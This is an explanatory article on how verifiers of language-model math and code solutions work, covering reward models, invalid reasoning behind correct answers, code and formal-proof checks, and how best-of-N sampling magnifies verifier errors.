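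Guaranteeing that a verifier rejects faulty solutions from any source requires more information. Balcan and colleagues assume that a trusted solver supplies all the acceptable solutions to each training problem and that there are only finitely many possible steps. The learner can then create its own negative examples by replacing a step in each acceptable solution with every other possible step. With about as many training problems as the formula above requires, it can learn a verifier that, on most new problems, accepts exactly the solutions the trusted solver would give.

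That verifier also rejects valid solutions that the trusted solver wouldn't produce, which is a serious limitation. The negative examples are impractical for ordinary language, too. If a step could be any sequence of 10 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, each step would have about 10⁴⁷ alternatives.

When a problem has too many correct solutions to list, the trusted solver can supply one at random. The learner keeps every candidate verifier that accepts all the training solutions, and its final verifier accepts a new solution only if all the remaining candidates do. Since the perfect verifier is always among them, the final verifier never accepts a faulty solution. But one overly strict candidate can block correct solutions until a training example eliminates it, so in the worst case the number of examples needed to accept most correct solutions grows in proportion to |H|, not its logarithm.

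| Training data | What the verifier can learn | Growth in examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Random solutions with the first error marked | To make few errors on solutions from the same source | Logarithm of the number of candidates |
| Every acceptable solution to each problem | To accept exactly the acceptable solutions on most new problems | Logarithm of the number of candidates |
| One random correct solution to each problem | To accept most correct solutions on most new problems, and no faulty ones | Number of candidates, in the worst case |

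All three results still require new problems to come from the same distribution as the training problems. These theorems don't guarantee that an ordinary ORM will work with a new generator, because its labels don't even mark the first error. It may still work in practice, as the verifiers trained by Lee and colleagues did with four other generators.

### How often right answers have invalid reasoning

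Early evidence suggested that outcome labels might reward invalid reasoning only weakly. At DeepMind, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained 70-billion-parameter models on GSM8K for *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. For each method, human raters looked for wrong steps in solutions to 200 problems where the final answer was correct.

| How the model chose among 96 solutions | Right answers with a wrong step | Range between raters |
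|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 11.4% | 4.8–18.0% |
| ORM | 4.4% | 0.6–8.3% |
| PRM | 3.5% | 0.5–6.5% |

The generator in this table was trained on human-written solutions. The lower end of each range counts only errors that both raters found, and the upper end counts errors that either rater found. The ranges for the ORM and PRM overlap so much that the difference between them means little.

The ORM reduced invalid reasoning even though its labels recorded only whether the final answer was correct. Uesato and colleagues report that its predictions agreed more closely with labels for the steps than with the labels it was trained on, though they caution that this may be specific to GSM8K. On easy word problems, few wrong methods lead to the right number, so valid steps are a good sign that the answer is right. They are a weaker sign on problems where shortcuts often produce the right answer.

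Among the models trained with reinforcement learning directly on final answers, those that hadn't learned from human-written solutions each had wrong steps in at least 12.4% of their right answers. The paper's summary states this of every model trained that way, but its results include one that had learned from human-written solutions, then used an ORM to choose among its solutions, and had a rate of 3.7%.

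Two later studies found much higher rates on harder problems. Mang and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, with rewards for correct answers and another with rewards for sound reasoning. Four annotators with advanced mathematical training judged the solutions. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two larger reasoning models. Mathematics graduate students labelled each solution, and different experts reviewed the labels in three rounds.

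| Problems | Study | Right answers | Invalid reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 sample | Mang and colleagues | 316 | 14% |
| AIME 2024 | Mang and colleagues | 71 | 41% |
| AMC 2023, another American contest | Mang and colleagues | 236 | 45% |
| OlympiadBench sample | Mang and colleagues | 236 | 53% |
| OpenMathReasoning sample | Guo and colleagues | 52 | 42% |
| Chinese olympiad, preliminary round | Guo and colleagues | 52 | 46% |
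| International Mathematical Olympiad | Guo and colleagues | 13 | 100% |

Mang and colleagues' rates combine both versions of their model. For the version rewarded for correct answers, annotators found invalid reasoning in 152 of 403 right answers (38%). In the other study, the figure was 59 of 117 (50%). Both rates are far higher than the rate Brown and colleagues found on grade-school problems.

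These percentages depend on how strict the judges were. Mang and colleagues sorted the flaws they found in the answer-rewarded model into six types:

| Flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked condition | Dividing by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 | 22 |
| Generalising from a few cases | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then claiming a rule for all n | 21 |
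| Miracle step | Deriving x = −827, then writing the correct x = 73 on the next line | 21 |
| Unproved assumption | Assuming that the largest triangle is equilateral | 18 |
| Error that doesn't affect the answer | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when only the absolute value matters | 15 |

One more sentence may be enough to fix an unchecked condition, while a miracle step leaves the answer unsupported. The stricter study also counted some nearly sound solutions as invalid. One of its examples asks how likely a station is to use password A in week 7 if it used A in week 1 and each week picks at random from the three passwords it didn't use the week before. The solution correctly applies P(n+1) = (1 − P(n))/3 six times and gets 61/243. It then confirms the result with a general formula that has a sign error, which a second sign error cancels. Guo and colleagues call the derivation flawed, though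 the six applications of the recurrence had already established the answer.

Miracle steps may come from memory. Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the benchmark. On AIME, which has 1,000 possible answers, 64 random guesses would include the correct one only 6.4% of the time. The model's 64 answers included the correct one for 83% of problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other flaws. This fits the idea that the model recalls an answer and then jumps to it, but there were so few miracle steps that the difference is only suggestive, and the researchers describe the link as correlational.

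Larger models make these mistakes too. Mang and colleagues selected 32 problems on which all of their small model's right answers had invalid reasoning. They then tested four leading models from 2025, whose right answers had invalid reasoning in between 4 of 29 cases (GPT-5) and 12 of 25 (o4-mini). Because the researchers chose problems prone to this failure, these figures don't show how common it is overall. The o4-mini model also tended to leave out steps, which made its reasoning harder to assess.

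### When invalid reasoning matters

Invalid reasoning can be harmless if a user only wants the answer. In one problem from Guo and colleagues, a function f satisfies f(0) = 1008 and two inequalities, and the task is to find f(2016)/2016. The solution assumes without proof that f is quadratic, finds a quadratic that meets the conditions, and correctly answers 504. Since the question implies only one answer, any function that meets the conditions will give it. The assumption is therefore a sensible shortcut in a contest, though a proof would have to justify it.

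A verifier has to decide whether to accept a solution before anyone knows whether the answer is right. If it accepts crossing out the shared digit in 16/64, it will probably also accept it in 12/24, where the answer is wrong and accepting it is a false positive. The harm from accepting a flawed method depends on how often the method gives the right answer. Leaving aside zeros, crossing out a shared digit works for only four fractions below 1 with two-digit numerators and denominators: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. Assuming that the largest triangle is equilateral works much more often, so a verifier that accepts this assumption may still choose answers well.

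Proofs and teaching are different because the user needs the reasoning to be right. None of the 13 solutions with right answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems had sound reasoning, so none would have been acceptable as a proof. Uesato and colleagues point out that a tutor can easily filter out solutions with wrong answers, but will have a much harder time finding those that reach the right answer but teach a wrong method.

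Accepting invalid reasoning can also harm a generator trained on the verifier's scores, because rewarding a lucky solution makes the generator more likely to use the same method again. The two models trained by Mang and colleagues provide some evidence of this. One was rewarded for answers alone. The other was rewarded for its reasoning, which a small verifier scored against a ten-point marking scheme that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for each training problem. With 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the model rewarded for its reasoning found the right answer to 83.9% of the problems, compared with 57.9% for the other model. It had at least one right answer whose reasoning Gemini also accepted on 62.6% of the problems, compared with 26.7%.

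Better reasoning may therefore lead to better answers, but some of the gain could come from Gemini's knowledge, which the marking schemes passed to only one of the models. The paper also reports a 71% fall in miracle steps, from 175 to 50, but that count leaves out solutions that Gemini gave full marks, which the second model was trained to earn. The human annotators found a much smaller improvement in reasoning overall. The share of right answers with invalid reasoning fell from 38% to 33% (153 of 457).

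## Checking calculations with outside tools

A verifier that only writes text does arithmetic as the generator does, by predicting one token after another. It can write a wrong number, or copy one from the solution without recalculating it. *T1* (Kang, Jeong and Cho, 2025) gives an example in which the task is to find x, given that half of 3x − 9 is x + 37. The candidate solution correctly writes (3x − 9)/2 = x + 37, but then multiplies both sides by 2 and gets 3x − 9 = 2x + 374 instead of 2x + 74. It arrives at x = 383, when the correct answer is 83.

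A small chain-of-thought verifier approved every step, describing the calculations without carrying them out. On the faulty line, it commented that multiplying by 2 eliminates the fraction, which is true but has nothing to do with the number 374. It later wrote that x = 374 − 9, which is 365, but still accepted 383.

Kang and colleagues then had a small model write a program to check the same solution. The program solved the original equation with SymPy, a Python library for algebra, compared the result with 383 and printed "False". *AgentV-RL* uses the term "external grounding" for evidence that comes from outside the verifier, such as a program's output, a retrieved document or a formal proof.

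Running code helps because the interpreter works only from the program, so a wrong number elsewhere in the solution can't influence the calculation. The model still chooses what to calculate, writes the program and interprets the output, and it can make a mistake at any of these steps.

Kang and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with 1 billion parameters, calculations to check that added and subtracted between three and ten three-digit numbers. Each length had 500 correct results and 500 that were wrong by at most 5%. When the model reasoned in words, its accuracy fell as the calculations got longer. When it wrote code instead, most of that decline disappeared.

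### A code filter for small verifiers

T1 uses code as a filter in front of an ordinary verifier. From N candidate solutions to a problem x, it chooses the solution y with the highest value of

f(x, y) × r(x, y)

Here r is the score from a PRM or a chain-of-thought verifier, and f is 1 if the solution passes the code check and 0 if it fails. The model writes four programs for each solution, and the solution passes if at least one of them prints "True". The same small model, trained separately for each job, generates the solutions, writes the programs and gives the scores. GPT-4o-mini supplied the example programs and written checks, and a larger PRM supplied the step scores.

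On MATH500, adding the filter to the 1-billion-parameter chain-of-thought verifier had these effects:

| | Written checks only | With the code filter |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 78% | 74% |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 18% | 8% |
| Accepted solutions that are correct | 62% | 77% |

The middle row is derived from other numbers in the paper, which does not report it directly. The filter removed more than half of the false positives. It also removed a few correct solutions, mostly because of faulty code.

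The paper's best-known result is that Llama 1B with the filter beat Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500, but the small model had up to 64 attempts at each problem and the large one had only one. In a fairer test, with 64 solutions per problem in both cases, a 1-billion-parameter written verifier with the filter selected better answers than an 8-billion-parameter one without it. The filter helped less as the written verifier grew, but it still helped at 8 billion parameters.

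Kang and colleagues explain the benefit as a saving in memory. They consider a verifier that judges whether a + b = c, where a and b are whole numbers below M. They claim that any learner that comes close to the lowest possible error without a tool must satisfy

I(X; θ | P) = Ω(M³)

X is the training data, θ is the trained model's weights, and P is the distribution that the data comes from. The mutual information I measures how much information the weights contain about the training data, and Ω(M³) means it grows at least as fast as M³. The paper shows that the mutual information can be zero if the learner has a tool that tests whether a + b = c.

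The claim about learners without a tool is too strong, because a learner can add large numbers without memorizing every sum. Schoolchildren do it by learning the sums of single digits and a rule for carrying. A model that learned addition as a table would have to store a great deal, since numbers below 1,000 allow about 2 billion possible combinations of a, b and c. But a learner that ignored its training data and always returned a program for column addition would make no errors, and its weights would contain no information about the data. The theorem therefore describes a model that hasn't learned the general method. The experiment with three-digit numbers is better evidence that small models haven't learned it.

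According to a second theorem, if a generator is right half the time and the verifier keeps accepting the same share of correct solutions, rejecting more wrong solutions always improves best-of-N. The real filter didn't meet the second condition, since that share fell from 78% to 74%, but the gain in precision more than made up for the loss.

### Running code in the middle of a check

T1's code check is separate from its written check. The verifier in *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, April 2026) can pause its written check, run Python and continue from the result.

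The verifier checks each solution twice. The forward check starts from the problem and asks whether each step follows from the earlier ones. The backward check starts from the final answer and asks what must be true for it to be right. Its purpose is to catch solutions that read well but ignore one of the problem's conditions. Both checks have three stages:

1. In the planning stage, the verifier lists what it needs to check, without checking anything yet.
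2. In the validation stage, it works through the list and can call Python up to three times.
3. In the verdict stage, it reviews its findings and answers "true" or "false".

The solution's score is the probability of "true", averaged over the two checks.

A single model, Qwen3-4B, learned to do both. It first trained on 15,000 example checks whose verdicts matched the known labels, then went through reinforcement learning on another 50,000 examples. For each solution, the model wrote eight checks. Each check earned 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one, and training made the checks that scored above the group's average more likely. The researchers left Python's output out of the training loss so that the model wouldn't memorise it. The reward depends only on the verdict and not on whether the reasons are sound, as with DeepSeek's first proof verifier.

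One of the paper's examples asks for a + b, given that

(3t² + 5t + a)(4t² + bt − 2) = 12t⁴ + 26t³ − 8t² − 16t + 6

The candidate solution expands the left side and sets the number in front of each power of t equal to the one on the right. It gets two of them wrong:

| Term | Solution's coefficient | Correct coefficient | Value on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| t³ | 3b + 20 | 3b + 20 | 26 |
| t² | 4a + 5b − 10 | 4a + 5b − 6 | −8 |
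| t | −2a − 4b + 10 | ab − 10 | −16 |
| Constant | −2a | −2a | 6 |

The constant term gives a = −3. The solution then uses its wrong equation for the t term, which gives b = 11/2 and a final answer of 5/2. The t³ term gives b = 2. With a = −3 and b = 2, all four correct equations hold, so a + b = −1.

During the backward check, the verifier expanded the product correctly by hand and then had Python expand it. Python's output showed the two wrong coefficients, but it only confirmed what the verifier had already written. The verifier could have shown that the solution was wrong without expanding the product, by substituting b = 11/2 into the solution's first equation, 3b + 20 = 26, which gives 36.5 on the left. It did make this substitution at the end of its check. However, it missed that the solution's faulty equation for t gives b = 8, not 11/2, when a = −3.

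The example of a forward check uses no code. The equation x¹⁰ + (13x − 1)¹⁰ = 0 has ten complex roots in five conjugate pairs, and the task is to add up 1/(r r̄) over the pairs, where r̄ is the conjugate of r. The candidate solution answers 0, but the correct answer is 850. The sum can't be 0 because every term equals 1/|r|², which is positive. The verifier rejected the solution mainly by testing its claims about the roots. It worked out two coefficients by hand and used them to show that the roots don't add up to 0.

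### How much of AgentV-RL's lead comes from Python

The abstract of *AgentV-RL* reports an improvement of 25.2% over state-of-the-art ORMs. The figure is a lead of 25.2 percentage points over one ORM, Skywork-V2-Llama-8B, on MATH500. Each verifier chose from the same 128 solutions per problem, written by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Results from elsewhere in the paper show where the lead comes from, both on MATH500 and on Gaokao2023, a set of problems from China's college entrance examination:

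| Verifier | MATH500 | Added | Gaokao2023 | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B | 53.8% | – | 39.7% | – |
| Qwen3-4B, text only, no further training | 72.4% | 18.6 points | 51.9% | 12.2 points |
| AgentV-RL without Python | 77.4% | 5.0 points | 55.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentV-RL with Python | 79.0% | 1.6 points | 57.4% | 2.3 points |

Almost three quarters of the lead on MATH500 existed before Zhang, Fu and colleagues trained anything. Qwen3-4B is a reasoning model that writes out a check, while Skywork's model gives a score based on human preferences and comes from the older Llama family. The 18.6 points therefore combine the effects of written reasoning, a different kind of training label and a different underlying model. Another preference-based ORM in the comparison, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, scored higher than Skywork's model, at 55.4%.

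The next 5.0 points also combine the effects of the training, the three-stage format and the second check. The complete verifier writes about three times as much text per solution as the base model, so part of this gain may come from more computation. One of the paper's tables makes the effect of training harder to judge because it lists the trained verifier's scores under a heading for untrained models, which is probably a labelling mistake.

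Python itself added 1.6 points on MATH500, or 8 problems out of 500, and less than a point when there were fewer solutions to choose from. The effect on Gaokao2023 was slightly larger. On the easier problems in GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a PRM with 7 billion parameters and no tools, scored 95.4%, while the full AgentV-RL system scored 93.3%. However, the PRM scored 8.8 points lower than AgentV-RL on MATH500.

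The gain may be small partly because the verifier seldom ran code. It averaged 1.6 Python calls when its verdict was right and 1.3 when its verdict was wrong, and it made no calls in at least half of the wrong cases. About a tenth of its calls ended in an error. Zhang, Fu and colleagues suggest that using tools more helps the verifier reach correct verdicts. Alternatively, the verifier may make more calls on solutions with a lot of calculation, and these may also be easier to judge.

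The paper also tests the verifier with web search instead of Python on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document. The verifier judged 66% of the sampled answers correctly, compared with 40% for Qwen3-4B. The paper doesn't report this test without search, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the documents.

### Where tools help most

Most solutions mix calculations with statements that a program can't run. Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026), in *VeryTrace*, separate the two, using a language model to translate each solution into four types of step:

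| Step | Content | How VeryTrace checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | A formula and its result | A program evaluates the formula |
| Assume | A fact from the problem or background knowledge | A language model compares it with the problem |
| Deduce | A claim, its premises and a rule of inference | A language model judges whether the claim follows |
| Conclude | The final answer | A language model judges whether the earlier claims support it |

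A program also checks that each step relies only on earlier steps and that the solution never breaks a condition that can be written as a formula, such as "the robot is not at (2, 3)". If any check fails, the generator receives a description of the fault and revises its solution, up to five times. VeryTrace therefore repairs one solution at a time rather than choosing among many.

A program could detect errors in two of the three wrong solutions that an ORM scored highly, the song and line solutions, because each contains a false equation. The arithmetic in the streaming solution is correct, so a model would still have to detect the misread price.

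Zhong and colleagues tested VeryTrace on 30 problems from AIME 2025, on planning a robot's route around obstacles on a grid, and on working out family relationships from short stories. They compared it with Chain-of-Verification, in which a model writes questions about its own draft and uses the answers to correct it. These results are for Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, which both solved the problems and did all the checking:

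| Task | No check | Chain-of-Verification | VeryTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 83.3% | 86.7% | 90.0% |
| Robot planning | 60.3% | 70.0% | 89.3% |
| Family relationships | 36.0% | 70.3% | 70.0% |

The AIME gain is two more problems solved than with no check and one more than with Chain-of-Verification, too few to mean much. The planning result is more convincing because it comes from 300 trials and the difference is much larger. A program can track a robot's position and direction exactly, but there is little for it to calculate in the stories about families. Some of the planning gain may still come from the up to five chances to revise.

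With Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as the solver, AIME accuracy rose from 3.3% to 26.7%. That gain is harder to interpret because the Qwen model still did the checking, so Llama received feedback from a much stronger solver.

T1's filter showed a similar pattern on MATH500. It helped most in algebra, number theory, and counting and probability, but lowered accuracy in geometry. It improved results at difficulty levels 2 to 4 and slightly worsened them at level 5, the hardest. The gains were small on GSM8K, which has easier problems, except for a model with only 360 million parameters.

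Code seems to help most when the verifier can't do a calculation reliably but can write a program that does. It helps little on easy problems, because written checks already work well. Geometry and very hard problems are difficult to turn into a short program. As models improve at arithmetic, the benefit should shift towards longer calculations. Scientific American's 2026 article *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes models' answers to research-level problems in which a crucial mistake is buried deep in a tedious calculation, where a reader can easily miss it. Code could help even a strong verifier find such mistakes.

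### The right calculation of the wrong thing

A program that only repeats a solution's arithmetic can't detect when the solution does the wrong calculation. It would pass the kennel solution that stops after calculating the food for one day and the primes solution that gives 25/36.

A program that solves the problem afresh is a stronger check. It could list all 36 pairs of primes, count the ones with an even sum and get 26. Because it goes through every pair, it would include the pair of twos that both GPT-4o and its verifier overlooked. But this only works if the verifier has interpreted the problem correctly. If a model misses the word "each" when it reads the streaming problem, it will probably leave it out of the program too.

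VeryTrace guards against one version of this mistake. A model first lists the problem's facts and conditions without seeing the solution, because a model that had seen it might leave out a condition that the solution breaks. A second step then translates the solution. Combining the two steps lowered accuracy by about 6 points on small planning problems and by one problem on AIME, but raised it slightly on problems about family relationships.

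A verifier can write a faulty program even when it interprets the problem correctly. In another example from T1, a & b is defined as √(ab + a) / √(ab − b), and the task is to find 9 & 2. The solution's answer, √27/√16 = 3√3/4, is correct. A written check accepted it, but the program rejected it. Python had turned 27/16 into the decimal 1.6875, so the program compared a decimal square root with the exact expression 3√3/4. Its equality test required both to have the same form, so it returned "False" even though their values were the same. Comparing them with a small tolerance would have avoided the error.

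Faulty programs can also let wrong solutions through. Kang and colleagues compared the verdicts of programs written by small models with those of programs written by GPT-4o-mini. The 1-billion-parameter model's programs rejected 69% of the solutions that GPT-4o-mini's programs rejected, and an 8-billion-parameter model's programs did no better. GPT-4o-mini's programs agreed with 87% of the 1-billion-parameter model's rejections. Kang and colleagues misinterpret this figure when they write that the smaller model filters out more than 85% of incorrect solutions.

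Retrieved documents raise a similar difficulty, because a document may be accurate but irrelevant. For questions from MMLU-Pro, T1 searches Wikipedia for three documents and asks the model whether they contradict any claim in the solution. If the documents don't mention a claim, the model treats it as correct, so the filter will approve almost any solution when the documents are irrelevant. Overall, the Wikipedia filter did better than a PRM alone, but its results were somewhat unstable. The results improved a lot when GPT-4o wrote a document for each question. This shows what ideal documents might achieve, but GPT-4o may also have put the answer in some of them.

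### When the tool itself is wrong

A verifier can ask for the right calculation and still get a wrong result, for example because of a software bug or outdated data. *When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) studied how models respond to such results. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 31 problems using calculation tools. In half the trials, a hidden program was set to replace one tool result with a plausible false one. In one case, the tool gave the value of 2x² − 2 at x = 3 as 88/5 instead of 16.

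With accurate tools and no extra check, both models got every graded answer right. These are their results when they received a false one:

| Type of check | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% (21 of 29) | 81.5% (22 of 27) |
| Required second look at the answer | 100% (28 of 28) | 100% (27 of 27) |
| Optional review by a fresh copy of the model | 79.3% (23 of 29) | 80.0% (20 of 25) |
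| Optional check by a different calculation | 79.3% (23 of 29) | 84.6% (22 of 26) |

The optional checks helped little because the models seldom used them. They used a fresh review in 7 of 54 trials and a different calculation in 19 of 55. The final answer was right in 25 of these 26 cases, but the models may have used the checks mainly when the error was easy to spot. Running code is also optional for AgentV-RL's verifier, and it often ran none before giving a wrong verdict.

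The perfect scores for the required second look overstate how well it would work in practice. Each fault affected only one call, and in 11 of the 55 trials the model repeated the call and received the true value. A software bug would give the same wrong value again, so a different calculation, such as substituting a root back into the original equation, would be more useful. The problems were also easy enough for the models to solve without tools. But the instruction to use tools instead of calculating by hand may have made the models more trusting than usual.

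Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi tested models that solve problems, not models that verify solutions. False tool results would probably affect a verifier mainly by making it reject correct solutions, as random errors in its own arithmetic would.

### Formal proof

The strongest external check is a formal proof. A person or a model writes both the theorem and its proof in a language with exact rules, such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from those rules, regardless of how fluent the writing is. If a proof about the six primes left out the case where both numbers are 2, the program would report that the proof was incomplete.

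A system that samples formal proofs can return any one that Lean accepts, so it doesn't need to rank them and succeeds whenever at least one is valid.

The difficult part of using a proof assistant is translating the problem into a formal statement. Zhong and colleagues point out that proof assistants require expert knowledge, and that a complete translation is often impractical for problems stated in ordinary language. A translated theorem can also differ from the intended one. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0 when both are natural numbers. The claim that a − b is never negative is false for ordinary whole numbers, but Lean will accept a proof of it if the translation uses natural numbers. Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem.

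Formal proof matters most when there is no reference answer and few people can judge the reasoning. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), published in February with the company's attempts at ten research-level problems, says that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Many of the proofs have Lean versions. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI warns that some results without a Lean version could contain issues and promises to correct them quickly.

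The first corrections came within a day. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on October 7 after someone found a sign error in a proof, and that it revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version at that point. A human or a model could overlook a sign error in a long written proof, but Lean would catch it in a complete formal one.

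A valid proof may not be new. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had published Lean versions with an earlier set of ten results, announced around the start of August. Experts later told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Lean checks whether a proof follows from its premises, so it can't detect a missing citation.

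## How best-of-N selection magnifies verifier errors

Lean rejects every invalid proof, so sampling more proofs can only raise the chance of success. Most other verifiers accept some wrong solutions, and each extra sample may be a wrong solution that the verifier accepts. The verifier's errors limit accuracy if it only accepts or rejects solutions, but accuracy can fall as N grows if the system returns the solution with the highest score.

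### The accuracy ceiling

For a single problem, let p be the share of the generator's solutions that are correct, and let T and F be the verifier's true-positive and false-positive rates. The system returns a random accepted solution, or nothing if the verifier accepts none.

If at least one sample passes, the chance that the returned solution is correct is the verifier's precision on that problem:

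ceiling = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

This ceiling doesn't depend on N. Drawing more samples only makes it more likely that at least one will pass. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the accuracy for N independent samples:

accuracy = ceiling × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ), where s = pT + (1 − p)F is the chance that a sample passes

Accuracy rises towards the ceiling and levels off, but never falls. With T = 0.9, the formula gives these results:

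| | N = 1 | N = 8 | N = 32 | N = 128 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.4, F = 0.1 | 36% | 85% | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| p = 0.05, F = 0.1 | 4.5% | 23% | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| p = 0.05, F = 0.01 | 4.5% | 30% | 69% | 83% | 83% |
| p = 0.05, oracle | 5% | 34% | 81% | 99.9% | 100% |

The same verifier has a ceiling of 86% on the easier problem and 32% on the hard one because the starting odds differ. Filtering multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by T/F, which is 9 here. On the easier problem, this raises the odds from 2:3 to 6:1. On the hard problem, it raises them from 1:19 to only 9:19, so an accepted solution is still more likely to be wrong than right.

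On hard problems, reducing false positives raises the ceiling far more than accepting more correct solutions does. Raising T from 0.9 to 1 would lift the ceiling from 32% to only 34%, while cutting F from 0.1 to 0.01 would lift it to 83%. A ceiling of 90% would require an F of about 0.005.

Hard problems are also the main reason to draw many samples, since eight samples are nearly enough for the easier problem in the table. As N grows, most of the remaining gains have to come from hard problems, where the verifier's acceptances are least reliable.

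The ceiling for a set of problems is the average of the ceilings for each problem. Putting the average p into the formula overstates it. For example, if p is 0.5 for half the problems and 0.04 for the rest, the average p is 0.27. With T = 0.9 and F = 0.1, the two ceilings are 90% and 27%, which average 59%, whereas putting 0.27 into the formula gives 77%.

Real problem sets can be this uneven. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averages 27% correct on the 128 competition-style problems that Brown and colleagues used. If the problems were all equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct solution 96% of the time. Iyengar calculates that the actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

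A very low false-positive rate does little harm when N is small. It lowers accuracy by at most N × F compared with a verifier that has the same T and no false positives. With ten samples and an F of 0.001, the loss is at most one percentage point.

### Unit tests as verifiers

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling for computer programs. Their verifier was the small set of tests that comes with each problem in HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks. They then ran the more extensive tests from HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to find out which accepted programs were correct.

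One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A program that also turned decimals into whole numbers passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers, but failed the extended ones.

The researchers collected at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task from each model. Programs that passed the original tests were more likely to be wrong if they came from a weaker model. For several models, even passing programs were correct less often than a single unfiltered attempt by GPT-4o, so with these tests as the verifier, no number of attempts would let those models match GPT-4o.

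Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, but such tasks were common. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of the programs that passed the tests were correct.

Stroebl and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the share of passing programs that are wrong, which is one minus precision. Iyengar describes his results as a replication of theirs, but he uses the term for F, the share of wrong programs that pass. The two quantities move in opposite directions as models improve. Across 17 models on HumanEval, F rose with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak early open model, to 31% for GPT-4o. A much larger share of GPT-4o's wrong programs pass, but it writes so few wrong programs that its passing programs are still more likely to be correct.

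For verifiers that give scores, the rise in F may come from using a fixed cutoff. Iyengar compared wrong MATH500 answers by Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. At a fixed cutoff, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more of the larger model's wrong answers. With a separate cutoff for each generator, set so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 did. The reward models seem to give higher scores to everything the larger model writes, right or wrong. This doesn't affect best-of-N with a single generator, where only the order of the scores matters.

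### When a wrong answer is worse than none

Stroebl and colleagues also report that the best number of attempts is often below 10. Accuracy in the formula never falls as N grows, but their score also subtracts a penalty for wrong programs. A correct program earns 1 point, returning nothing earns 0, and a wrong program that passes the tests loses 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. There is no penalty for computation.

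In their experiment, the system keeps trying until a program passes or it has made K attempts. They drew 200 programs per task, shuffled their order 1,000 times and calculated the average reward for each K. At a penalty of 4, the best K was at most 5 for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. At a high enough penalty, the best K was 0.

Later attempts are riskier because the tasks that remain are harder. A model usually solves an easy task within a few attempts, so a task on which several programs have failed is probably hard. The researchers describe this with a simple model in which every task is either easy or hard. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, 58% of tasks are easy, with 87% of attempts correct, and 42% are hard, with 13% correct. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. These values give the following results:

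| Attempt | Chance that the task is hard | Chance that a passing program is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 84% |
| 2 | 83% | 58% |
| 3 | 97% | 42% |

If a wrong program carries a penalty of c, an attempt is worthwhile only when a passing program would be correct with probability above c/(1 + c). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 80% for 4 and 89% for 8. In this model, the best limit is therefore two attempts for a penalty of 1, one for 4 and none for 8.

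The low limits on attempts depend heavily on the penalty assumed for a wrong program. If a wrong program is no worse than no program, the penalty is 0 and further attempts never reduce the reward. The researchers don't estimate the penalty for any real use, though they note that a bug in security software could do far more harm than a correct program does good. The limits also vary between models. For the Code Llama and Command families, the best number of attempts was much higher at low penalties, and the researchers could not explain why.

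The experiment also used human-written tests, which rejected no correct programs. Tests written by a language model would probably reject some, but Stroebl and colleagues left that case for later work.

### Only the highest scores matter

With numerical scores, best-of-N returns a single solution, so a few overrated ones can do a lot of damage. Suppose that 2% of samples are wrong solutions that outscore every correct one. The chance that N samples include at least one of them is

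1 − 0.98ᴺ

which is 15% at N = 8, 48% at N = 32 and 92% at N = 128. Whenever one appears, best-of-N returns a wrong solution.

Suppose also that the verifier ranks every other wrong solution below every correct one. Best-of-N then succeeds when the samples include a correct solution and none of the overrated ones:

accuracy = 0.98ᴺ − (0.98 − p)ᴺ

| | N = 1 | N = 8 | N = 24 | N = 32 | N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
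| p = 0.4 | 40% | 84% | 62% | 52% | 8% |
| p = 0.05 | 5% | 29% | 44% | 43% | 8% |

Accuracy rises at first because drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one is correct. It then falls because more samples also make it more likely that the verifier overrates an incorrect one. Accuracy peaks at about 24 samples on the hard problem but at only 6 on the easier one, because a few samples usually include a correct solution to the easier problem.

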